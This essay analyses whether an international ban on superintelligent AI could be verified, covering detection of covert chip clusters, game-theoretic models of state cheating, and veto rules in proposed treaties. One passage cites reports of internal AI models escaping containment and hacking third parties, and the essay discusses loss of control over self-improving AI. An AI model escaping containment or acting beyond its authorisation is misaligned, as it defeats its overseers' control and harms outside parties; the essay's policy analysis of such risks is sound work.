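New chips are much easier to follow because so few firms supply them. TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared site, a covert project would have to rely on chips that its government had hidden before the ban, and could not easily replace them as they failed. A government that expected to sign a ban would therefore have a reason to stockpile chips during the negotiations.

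### Finding the building

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Infrared images can provide further evidence, because almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. They conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They also warn that this threshold rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

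Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check. A site with 100 chips uses no more power than a medium-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses.

People can expose a secret project of any size, though a small one has fewer people who might talk. Large clusters need constant repair. Teague and his co-authors cite a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. They argue from this that underwater data centres would be an unlikely way to break a ban. For the same reason, a large secret run on land would need technicians nearby, and each would be a possible witness.

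Intelligence agencies can combine all these clues with intercepted messages and informants. *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a senior American official said in February 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned Nvidia chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew. If the claim is right, American intelligence can sometimes trace particular chips to a particular site. But other countries had only an anonymous official's word for it, and an accusation under a ban would need better evidence.

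| Method | What it can find | What it needs from the state under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Most chips, but not always where they are | Honest records, unless foreign suppliers have their own |
| Satellites | Sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Nothing |
| Electricity records | Sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Access to its power companies' data |
| Inspection | Sites of any size, once someone suspects them | Permission to enter |
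| Whistleblowers | Any size, but more likely with a large staff | Nothing, though they need protection |
| Espionage | No publicly known lower limit | Nothing |

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government is trying, hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

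### How better algorithms shrink the target

Progress in algorithms makes the search harder every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that MIRI cites, then the number of chips needed to repeat today's 29-day run after t years is

N = 100,000 / 3^t.

The number of chips needed would fall to about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two, 3,700 after three and 1,200 after four. Power use would fall from 130 megawatts to about 14 after two years and 5 after three. A project that satellites would almost certainly spot today could therefore become hard to see in two or three years. A government could start sooner by accepting a training run of nine and a half months, which needs only 10,000 chips now.

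Restrictions on research would slow algorithmic progress. If they cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the required cluster would take almost six years to shrink tenfold instead of about two. But a covert team would be working on its own algorithms, and outside estimates would not include its gains.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blogger's summary of the AI Futures Project's scenario, warns, like Miotti, that cheating will eventually need too little hardware to monitor. It places the limit of monitoring at the point when a university's hardware can train a dangerous AI. Ordinary devices still seem some way from that point. The same blog reports that the largest successful training run spread across distant sites reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on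 consumer hardware would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

### Research that needs very few chips

Developing the algorithms for an advanced model takes far less hardware than the final training run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

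Scher sees some limits on what researchers can do at that scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team eventually has to test them on a bigger, more visible cluster. Few people also have the skills to advance frontier AI. He thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate, few enough for a ban authority to track.

Most of Scher's 28 possible checks therefore target people and organisations. For covert projects he puts whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence work and interviews with researchers and officials. Companies still allowed to run existing models could have auditors on their premises, and an AI could review their code and report to inspectors only whether it had found a violation. Several employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. Some of these checks are not ready to use,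 and Scher says others may prove undesirable.

Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate is more plausible for companies and academics than for a government project, whose staff would have the state's permission and possibly its orders. Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare that taking part is a serious offence, even under orders. As a precedent, he cites a 1973 order in which the CIA director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. But a leader who had authorised a secret project could make the same declaration without meaning it.

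Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. Governments could monitor those systems more closely than they can lawfully monitor people. But a secret project that used them would need fewer scientists, so inspectors could learn less by interviewing researchers or watching whom a laboratory hires.

A ban would also remove one warning sign of secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the work had become secret. Under a ban, all forbidden research would disappear from the journals, so its absence would not suggest a secret program. Plan A would keep this sign because companies would still be publishing, and a team that stopped would stand out.

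### What a small covert project could achieve

A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes the project's estimate of how much compute a country could hide under the plan. A competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, at a date when the scenario expects the world to have many more chips than it has today.

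Unambiguous evidence is a demanding standard. American officials might strongly suspect a project of that size but be unable to prove it, and they would then have to decide whether to act on suspicion.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because compute limits how fast AI can improve itself. The group's best guess is that a developer with a tenth of the compute would go through an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

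If the same rule holds for larger reductions, a project with 1.5% of the compute, or 67 times less, would be slower by a factor of

6^(log₁₀ 67) ≈ 26.

An intelligence explosion that took the open projects six months would take the covert one about 13 years, with an 80% range of 5 to 22 years. Five years might well be shorter than the ban, and it would leave rivals less time to notice. The covert project would also have less progress to make if it started with AI already good enough to do most of the research.

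The AI Futures Project says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty". That uncertainty seems justified, because the calculation depends heavily on one guess about compute. The estimate also covers only Chinese cheating. The scenario assumes that the American government behaves well, so it leaves out the state with the most control over the chip supply.

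### When the suspect controls the supply

The United States supervises the companies whose sales records other countries would use. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers must identify their customers, have those customers identify theirs, and send the chips to an outside laboratory for testing. These rules give the US government better information about who owns which chips than any other government has. If an American agency bought chips for a secret project, only the agency and the seller might know that the records were incomplete.

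Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. This is the most important gap in their analysis for the monopoly argument, because the figure of a million untraced chips assumes that nobody falsified the records for the other chips.

Several other methods stop working against a state that refuses to cooperate. Outsiders cannot read its electricity records, fly over its territory or enter a military base without its consent. Secrecy laws can make it a crime for staff to speak about the work. If the state's officials also help to run the inspectorate, they will know which sites are under suspicion. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expected that the American and Chinese governments could run covert projects with more compute and knowledge than any outsider has.

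The United States still depends on foreign chip suppliers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan and, for memory, two South Korean companies. If both countries gave their production records to the ban authority, it could count American chips without relying on American data. For example, if the factories had shipped 5 million chips since the ban began but declared sites around the world had received only 4.8 million, someone would have to explain the other 200,000. However, Taiwan and South Korea both rely on American protection and might not want to ask the United States about missing chips.

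Factory records can also mislead about who is buying. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that TSMC made over three million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, for Chinese firms, sometimes in breach of American rules. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, also stockpiled dies and memory before controls took effect. Counting what factories produce is still a good check on the total, and will remain so while most of the factories are abroad.

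A secret project would also be vulnerable to foreign spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the United States could race towards superintelligence using hardware and software that China had already compromised, in laboratories whose culture resists strict security. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME the finding that Chinese spies could get into every new American AI data centre (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). China would therefore have a fair chance of learning about a secret American project. It might expose the project, or it might say nothing and steal the model, which would prevent an American monopoly but leave two governments breaking the ban.

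Then there are the staff. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists leaks among the main objections to the idea that an AI company could keep such work quiet, since the risk grows with the number of people who know and with the importance of the secret. How much it grows depends on how willing each person is to talk. Suppose 1,000 people work on a covert project for three years. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in any year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

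1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests a much lower rate of leaks. It employed roughly 30,000 people at its height, and Biopreparat had existed for about 16 years when Pasechnik defected. Treating him as the only leak in about half a million person-years of work gives the same AI project less than a 1% chance of exposure. That estimate is too low for most countries, because Soviet citizens could rarely leave the country and many of the programme's staff did not know they were breaking a treaty. American engineers can travel, talk to journalists and find another well-paid job. More than a thousand employees of AI companies publicly signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so some of them would probably object to a secret race.

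A ban authority could make it easier for whistleblowers to speak. Scher recommends anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret AI project would produce no fine to share, so member states would have to fund the rewards in advance. The American government would also have to let other countries pay its citizens to reveal classified work, which it would probably resist.

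### The United States and China compared

The United States could hide a large project more easily than China because it has so much more compute. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's total compute output at roughly 4% of Nvidia's.

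Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate implies that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To divert 100,000 of them, the Chinese government would have to take 5% of the country's compute away from companies that are already short of it. If American companies had 15 million, the US government would need less than 1%, which could go unnoticed. Huawei's chips are also less efficient than Nvidia's, so a Chinese site that relied on them would need more electricity for the same work and would be easier to find.

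Using satellite images and public documents, Cottier and Bye could see where builders had demolished villages to make room for the data centres, and estimated the site's AI capacity at up to 286 megawatts. If two researchers can do this from public sources, a government can do it for every site of that size in either country. But Huawei was not hiding the site, and had published documents about the servers it uses there.

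China has more control over its people and its chip industry than the United States does. Nvidia's sales records do not cover Huawei's chips, and hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips already do not appear in any official records. A Chinese engineer who wanted to expose a secret project would have no free press at home and would face severe punishment. American agencies would have to rely more on espionage in China than Chinese agencies would in the United States, where journalists, courts and congressional committees sometimes reveal secret programmes.

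Some Chinese compute is abroad, where others can see it. *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, cites an estimate that Chinese companies could remotely use about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, three-quarters of them in South-East Asia. On 19 November the United States began to require a licence before a foreign data centre could give a Chinese company more compute than about 750 H100s provide, with a 90-day grace period. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI reportedly gave up a $150 million lease in Indonesia. The rule gives the United States more control over how much compute Chinese companies can rent, but they are responding by moving their work to Huawei chips in China's own data centres, where American officials will find it harder to count how much compute they use.

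## Whether others' compliance makes cheating more tempting

A government that could hide an AI project would still need a reason to start one. According to the third premise of the monopoly argument, the reason is that a secret project can gain more when every rival has stopped than it would in an open race. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize, made the same argument about nuclear weapons around 1960.

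### Schelling on disarmament

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (first published in 1960), Schelling (2005) warned that an arms race might be more violent if it starts from a lower level, because cheating matters more "in a world with few arms". He thought Americans had stayed calm about the first Soviet satellite because they already had so many weapons that a Soviet lead of a year or two could not upset the balance.

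*The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980) includes a calculation that shows why the number of missiles on each side matters. The calculation assumes that a country needs about 100 of its missiles to survive a surprise attack so that it can retaliate, and that each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. The last column shows how many missiles a cheat would have to hide if both sides declared the same number.

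| Declared missiles on each side | Missiles needed for a successful attack | Hidden missiles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 200 | A handful |
| 400 | Over 800 | Over 400 |
| 800 | Over 2,400 | Over 1,600 |

At the lowest level of armament, a country could cheat effectively by hiding a few missiles in a barn, while at the highest it would have to hide twice as many as it declared. Schelling concluded that disarmament "might have to be completely successful in order not to be disastrous".

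Schelling (2009) returned to the subject in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, when several former American officials began calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons. He pointed out that the plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, and he thought only the fear of a whistleblower might stop a government from hiding some. A responsible government would want material available for a crisis, and would have to assume that other governments had kept some too. Every former nuclear power would have plans to rearm at very short notice and to attack its rivals' facilities first. On this account, suspecting that others are cheating is reason enough for a government to cheat, even if it does not want dominance.

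Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that powers able to agree on disarmament would have strong means of enforcing it and less desire to rearm. Another answer, which a Hudson Institute paper traces to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, is that a secret cache would be worth less to its owner because other countries could quickly rebuild their own weapons if it were discovered.

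An AI ban could use the same defence if its members kept chips and engineers ready to restart. This would shrink a cheat's lead, but it would also make it easier for any member to break out. It helps the ban that a government with hidden chips still has years of research ahead of it, whereas a hidden bomb is ready to use.

### 100,000 chips under Plan A and Plan S

Plan A lets companies keep improving AI slowly and in public. Plan S, a stricter alternative, would stop progress almost completely for decades. In an online discussion of the two, a reader suggested going further and destroying many of the world's AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. One of Plan A's authors thought this might be at least as good as Plan A, but worried about covert projects. A project with 100,000 secret chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a large one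 under Plan S.

The author imagined a 2040 in which people have got used to living without advanced computers and negotiations over how to restart AI safely are dragging on. Since 2030, a covert team has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient. The team is a few years from fully automating AI research and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that. The author thought it was unclear whether events would go this way.

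A hundred thousand chips are only about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips in the world today, but under Plan S they could be running all frontier research.

### A simple model of the choice

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A leader compares cheating with obeying the ban, which counts as zero.

- d is the chance that others catch the project in time to stop it.
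- S is the penalty if they do.
- r is the chance that the state loses control of the AI it builds.
- V is the value of an AI it can control.
- L is the loss if it cannot.

Cheating pays on average if

(1 − d)[(1 − r)V − rL] > dS.

Suppose r = 0.1, L = 100 and S = 60. If rivals are close behind, sole possession will not last long, so V might be 20. The bracket is then 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, and cheating is worthwhile only if d, the chance of being caught, is below 8 / (8 + 60), or about 12%. If rivals have stopped, V might be 100. The bracket then rises to 80, and inspectors and spies need more than a 57% chance of catching the project to deter it.

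Rivals' compliance also increases how much danger a leader will accept. By the earlier calculation, a leader with no risk of getting caught would cheat only if r, the chance of losing control, were below 17% when V is 20, or below 50% when V is 100. A leader who puts r at 50% or more would therefore not cheat in either case.

### What a covert project gives up

In the model, a cheater always gets the prize unless it is caught, but a real project working alone might fail. Developers in an open race learn from each other's papers and products and hire each other's staff, while a covert team under a strict ban would have to make its own discoveries. Young scientists would go into other fields, and after fifteen years few people outside the project would have trained a large model.

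Chip failures could also limit the project. The reader who proposed destroying the supply chain believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If 80% fail every five years and the project cannot replace them, 100,000 chips become 4,000 after ten years. Algorithms that are 10 to 100 times more efficient would make those 4,000 chips as useful as 40,000 to 400,000 were at the start, so the project could end up with anywhere from 40% to four times its original effective compute. A government could slow the loss of chips by keeping some in storage.

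The AI would then have to give the state usable power. The reader argued that this would be harder under a strict ban, because a state building robots, drones and chip factories would stand out in a world with few of them. Under Plan A, a state with a secretly superior AI could move a few per cent of the large public clusters out of reach of attack and connect the AI to existing robots and drones. This is a good objection to the view that Plan A is safer in every respect, though it is weaker if a superintelligence could dominate others by hacking and persuasion alone.

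A strict ban thus makes successful cheating more valuable but less likely. Suppose a covert project takes few resources to attempt but has only a 10% chance of finishing before its chips wear out or the ban ends. The expected gain falls from 80 to 8, and a 12% chance of detection is again enough to deter the project. Schelling's effect is therefore strongest if the ban begins when AI is already close to superintelligence, since a covert team would then have little left to do.

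### RAND's condition for restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models a race between two identical countries to develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to safety, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If either accelerates, both also lose c because of the extra danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than half. Otherwise, their chances are equal.

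Against a restrained rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Mutual restraint is stable if this gain is worth less than the danger:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

If the gain is worth more than c, each country accelerates regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. If the gain is worth less than c, they can settle on restraint, but they can also get stuck in a race because neither trusts the other.

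The strictness of a ban affects x. Suppose A − B is 100. If the country that obeys stays close behind and would win 40% of the time, restraint is stable when c exceeds 10. If it has stopped altogether and would almost never win, c has to exceed 50. This example applies RAND's model beyond its assumption that somebody will certainly develop AGI, but it supports Schelling's concern about strict disarmament.

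The same model also gives a reason to doubt the monopoly argument. If a rival is already accelerating, a country that joins in adds nothing to c, because the rival has already created the danger. If the rival is complying, a country that cheats creates the danger itself. So if the prize is the same in both cases, the rival's compliance makes cheating less attractive by c. Compliance makes cheating more tempting only if it increases the prize, or the chance of winning it, by enough to outweigh the risk the cheating country creates for itself.

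Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again and again until one of them develops AGI. Let p be the chance that neither does so in a given round, C what each country earns in that round if both hold back, and F what one earns by accelerating alone. If each keeps to one strategy throughout, restraint is stable when

[(1 − p) / p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

If the second bracket is 30, holding back has to earn only 1.6 more per round than accelerating when p is 95%, but 30 more when p is 50%. Holding back is therefore easier while AGI is distant. A covert project might meet the easier condition because it cannot openly sell its products, which keeps F low. But in every version of the game, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, so RAND emphasizes verification.

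### Whether obeying can be rational

In the formal model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a rival's compliance also makes it easier to obey. The paper is mostly the work of philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. The model assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If two equally capable countries are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and regard losing the race as worth nothing, the model's formulas imply that a country whose rival has paused should pause too if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the rival is racing, losing control would have to be at least 8.9 times as bad.

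If one country is ahead, the other has more reason to cheat. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both went at the same pace. The threshold for pausing then falls to 0.4 for the leader and rises to 2.8 for the follower, which would suggest that China is more likely to cheat than the United States. But the leader gives up little by pausing in this model, because a pause still ends with somebody winning, usually the leader. It would give up much more under a ban lasting decades.

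*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, makes the "no winner" argument without the mathematics. It contrasts superintelligence, whose behavior nobody can predict, with the atomic bomb, whose builders understood fairly precisely what it would do. The essay accepts that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks, and that distrust could prevent a pause even if they changed their minds.

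One opponent of a pause believes that no rational state could choose it, however dangerous superintelligence is. Countries in a long rivalry may cooperate because cheaters can be punished later, but others might never be able to punish the first country to reach superintelligence. The writer also argues that rivals could not tell a secret project from legitimate research until it was too late. And because a government cannot know the odds, in the writer's view, it should choose the option that minimizes its worst-case regret. That option is to cheat, because missing a permanent monopoly would be an enormous regret.

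RAND's repeated game partly answers this. It also ends when someone develops AGI, but restraint can survive as long as that is unlikely in any one round. The claim about detection is also too sweeping, because rivals can look for the chips and electricity a large secret site would need. The regret argument leaves out loss of control. A government that obeys may regret missing V, plus whatever it loses if a rival cheats and wins, while a government that cheats and loses control regrets L. If L is human extinction, most leaders would presumably consider it the greater regret, so they would obey if they followed the rule. When a reader made a similar objection, the writer accepted that the prize would then be a gamble but thought the verification problem remained.

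The writer replied with a better argument, that a pause selects for recklessness. The governments that worry most about losing control will obey, so any government that cheats is likely to be among the least careful. In the model, the outcome therefore depends on the lowest estimate of r among the states able to cheat, rather than the average.

### The temptation for enforcers

The states that run a ban are harder to catch cheating, because they help direct the search, and harder to punish. In the simple model, a penalty of 10 instead of 60 makes a large difference.

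| | Chance of detection needed to deter an ordinary member (S = 60) | Chance needed to deter a leading enforcer (S = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals close behind (V = 20, r = 0.1) | 12% | 44% |
| Rivals have stopped (V = 100, r = 0.1) | 57% | 89% |
| Rivals have stopped, and control is a coin toss (V = 100, r = 0.5) | None | None |

The reader who expected espionage to expose covert projects put the chance of detection above 70%. Under these invented figures, a 70% chance would deter an ordinary member but not a leading enforcer, which is also more likely to escape detection.

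A penalty of 10 may be too low, however, because an enforcer risks more than the treaty's own punishments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to win the race. He seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm it with acceptable losses. The paper calls this "a tall order". If an American president thought that being caught cheating carried a serious risk of war with China, S could easily exceed 60. Being caught would also probably end the ban and restart the race, a heavy loss for a government that had sponsored the ban out of fear.

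The same paper warns that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. That possibility would make the prize less valuable to most Americans, but more valuable to a president who wanted to be a dictator. The relevant V is therefore the value that whoever can authorise the project places on the prize.

V may also differ between the two main enforcers. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States focuses more on building the most advanced models, while China focuses more on spreading AI through its economy. If that difference lasted, sole possession would tempt China less than it would tempt the United States. But if the Chinese government suspected an American project, it would have a defensive reason to start its own.

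### Whether fear would last for decades

The last row of the table shows the "no winner" argument in numbers. A ban that relied on this argument would work only if every leader who could start a large secret project kept believing, possibly for decades, that they would probably lose control.

Fear of AI has grown. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites the declaration on the risks of frontier AI that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. The Center for American Progress described recent cases in which companies' internal models escaped containment and hacked third parties. The declaration and the institutes are fair evidence that officials take the danger seriously, but signing a declaration is easy for a government. They are much weaker evidence of what a leader would do with a real chance at sole control of AI. A successful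 ban would also prevent most of the accidents that keep people afraid.

Progress in safety research would reduce the fear for a better reason. The main purpose of most proposed bans is to give researchers time to lower r. With V at 100 and S at 60, a fall in r from 50% to 30% raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from zero to 40%. At 10% it is 57%. The temptation to cheat would therefore grow as the ban achieved its purpose, and before governments had agreed that it was safe to end the ban. The KU Leuven philosophers similarly suggest that pausing would stay rational only until the gains from more safety work were smaller than the gains from getting ahead of a rival.

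Fear also does less to prevent small violations than large ones. In the discussion of Plan A, one participant argued that if governments found AI very dangerous, they would set a lower limit on its capability and then be tempted to go slightly over it. A system just above the limit might seem only a little riskier than a permitted one. If a covert project took 20 steps, each with a 2% chance of disaster, the total risk would be about 33%. A leader might approve each step even if they would refuse to take the total risk all at once.

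Changes of leadership also raise the risk of cheating. Suppose the two main enforcers have six leaders each over 30 years, and each leader independently has a 10% chance of thinking the danger from AI small enough to justify cheating. The chance that at least one of the 12 does is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. The risk of successful cheating is lower, because advisers may object and a successor could close a project before it finished. Another participant in the discussion also pointed out that some governments would keep their word even when cheating looked advantageous. But a leader sceptical of the danger who took office late in the ban might need only a few years to finish, particularly if safety research had already produced much of what the project needed.

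## Votes and vetoes in proposed ban authorities

If ordering an inspection requires a member's vote, that member can lawfully block inspections of itself, even under a ban that requires every member to admit inspectors. This gives the member an exemption that the ban's text does not state. The size of the exemption depends mostly on whether the rules let an inspection go ahead when voters disagree.

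### A council of two

Article III of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI agreement, sets up an Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body. The technical body registers chips, checks how their owners use them and collects evidence of violations. The council at first has only two members, the United States and China. In its 2026 summary, MIRI describes them as the council's members "initially and perhaps ultimately". The council appoints the technical body's director-general for a four-year term and can recall them. It also sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections.

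All "proactive" council decisions need both votes, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions on its own.

| Matter | What it takes | If Washington and Beijing disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, in any member country | Written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site | No run |
| Larger run under an exception | Approval by the technical body, and no veto | No run |
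| Stricter training limit | The director-general can impose it for 30 days, then both must agree | The old limit returns |
| Challenge inspection | Both votes | No inspection |
| Finding that a party broke the rules | Both votes | No finding |
| Amendment | Both votes | No amendment |

The arrangements in the first two rows would restrain the great powers. A Chinese inspector could stop an American company's training run, and neither government could lawfully exempt itself over the other's objection. Scher and colleagues also point out that the consensus rule protects the ban against short-term pressure to relax it.

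But consensus makes the ban equally hard to tighten. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the council would have to cut the training limit to a ninth within two years to keep it as strict as before. A member that wanted more capable AI could block the cut by voting against it.

Challenge inspections have the same weakness. Under Article X any party can request one, but the council must approve it by consensus, and the article does not remove the suspected member's vote. If China asked to see a building in Nevada, the United States could block the inspection by voting no. Its duty to open the site within 24 hours would begin only after the council called for the inspection. Even then, the inspectors would need US approval, and the United States could face at most 20 inspections a year unless both members agreed to change that number.

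The procedure for disputes in Article XI does not remove the veto. An accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The complainant can then go to the council, which must determine that a violation took place before it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. The agreement does not define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that this finding needs no consensus. On the more natural reading it does, and an accused member of the two-member council would have to vote against itself. MIRI suggests that the council could act as a "neutral arbitrator", which it could do in a dispute between Brazil and India, for example, but not in one between its own members.

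The veto matters less at declared data centres, where every party accepts continuous checks without a council vote. Either member could still reject a checking method that the technical body proposed. Either could presumably also veto the body's judgement that a site's chips were impossible to verify, so the owner would not have to switch them off.

If the two governments agreed, they could both exempt themselves, since the director-general who judges whether an exception is safe owes the job to them. Approval would also help them legally, because the agreement presumes that training above the limits aims at superintelligence unless the run is authorised. Critics would then have to prove a breach of Article I to the two governments that had approved the run.

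The two could even amend Article I without the approval of a majority of all parties, which the nuclear treaty requires for amendments. Other members of the AI agreement can recommend changes, attend a review conference every three years and join council debates if invited, but they cannot vote on any of these matters.

### Independent verification in place of a vote

Scher and colleagues chose this design because no AI agreement would work without both countries, and neither would join one that went against its interests. They also wanted a council that could change the rules quickly, which is easier with fewer members. They leave its final membership to negotiators and expect that other states with significant power or leverage over AI might join.

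As the main remedy for distrust, Article X has the United States and China each run their own verification effort with their own intelligence services, so neither has to rely on the council. The technical body must give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. The INF Treaty is one precedent.

Neither the United States nor China would need a council vote before taking protective action under Article XII, which can include military strikes. The council would review an attack afterwards, but it would presumably need consensus to condemn it. If the United States blocked an inspection of a building and China bombed it, each could veto an official finding against itself.

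This remedy gives China a way to respond to an American veto, but it is weakest against work inside military facilities, where China would need it most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments may be unable to gather intelligence on such work by a rival. Challenge inspections could provide that information, and the notes to the agreement recommend them as a further assurance against secret projects. But a government hiding a project on a military base would have a strong reason to veto the inspection.

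The veto would itself be evidence, though perhaps not very strong evidence. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that the Nevada building contains a forbidden project. A guilty American government would refuse an inspection 95% of the time, and an innocent one would refuse half the time to protect military secrets. After a refusal, the probability of guilt is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 32%.

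If innocent governments refused only 5% of the time, it would be about 83%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a drawback of the veto. Making refusal lawful and easy encourages innocent governments to refuse, which makes the guilty ones harder to recognise.

Other countries would get much less from independent verification, because the technical body owes its full records only to the United States and China. If those two governments ran a forbidden project together, they would hold the best evidence of the project they were hiding. Japan could ask for an inspection, but either of them could block it.

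### What 52% of the votes would decide

Intelsat for AGI, the joint project Forethought designed, would have no formal veto. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Other members could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

With 52% of the votes, the United States could make every ordinary decision alone. For major decisions, Forethought proposes requiring two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, when to release a model's weights, whether an outside country is in good standing, and how to enforce the project's rules.

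The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other eight founders could supply them, but only if nearly all agreed, since the nine together would have 67%. Without the United States, everyone else combined would have at most 48%, too little to pass anything, so the United States could block any attempt to enforce the rules against it.

The United States might also be able to give itself permission to break away. Members need the project's approval for their own training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Forethought does not list approving such runs, or changing the limit, among the major decisions. The list may not be complete, but if these were ordinary decisions, the United States could approve its own run without any foreign votes. Other members would still have a right to oversight, but they would need American votes to enforce it.

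The companies' shares, which carry no votes, create another problem. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only shares that carried votes, the American share would rise to

52 / 77 ≈ 67.5%,

which is just over two-thirds. The United States would then need other countries only because of the rule on founding members. That rule is in Forethought's main proposal but missing from its draft treaty text, so negotiators who copied the draft could accidentally give the United States control of major decisions too.

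The original Intelsat gave the United States less freedom. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, the interim rules required the United States to find partners with another 12.5% of the votes on important matters. After 60 days the requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could meet without any European support. Forethought writes elsewhere that the permanent agreements capped the American share at 40%. The same cap on the AI project would stop the United States from passing ordinary decisions alone, though it could still block major ones. Forethought prefers 52% because it thinks the United States would be more likely to join and the project could decide faster.

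### Councils that can outvote a great power

The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives each of its 15 council members one vote and no veto. A simple majority can order a challenge inspection. If all 15 voted, eight of the ten elected members could send inspectors to a site over the objections of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

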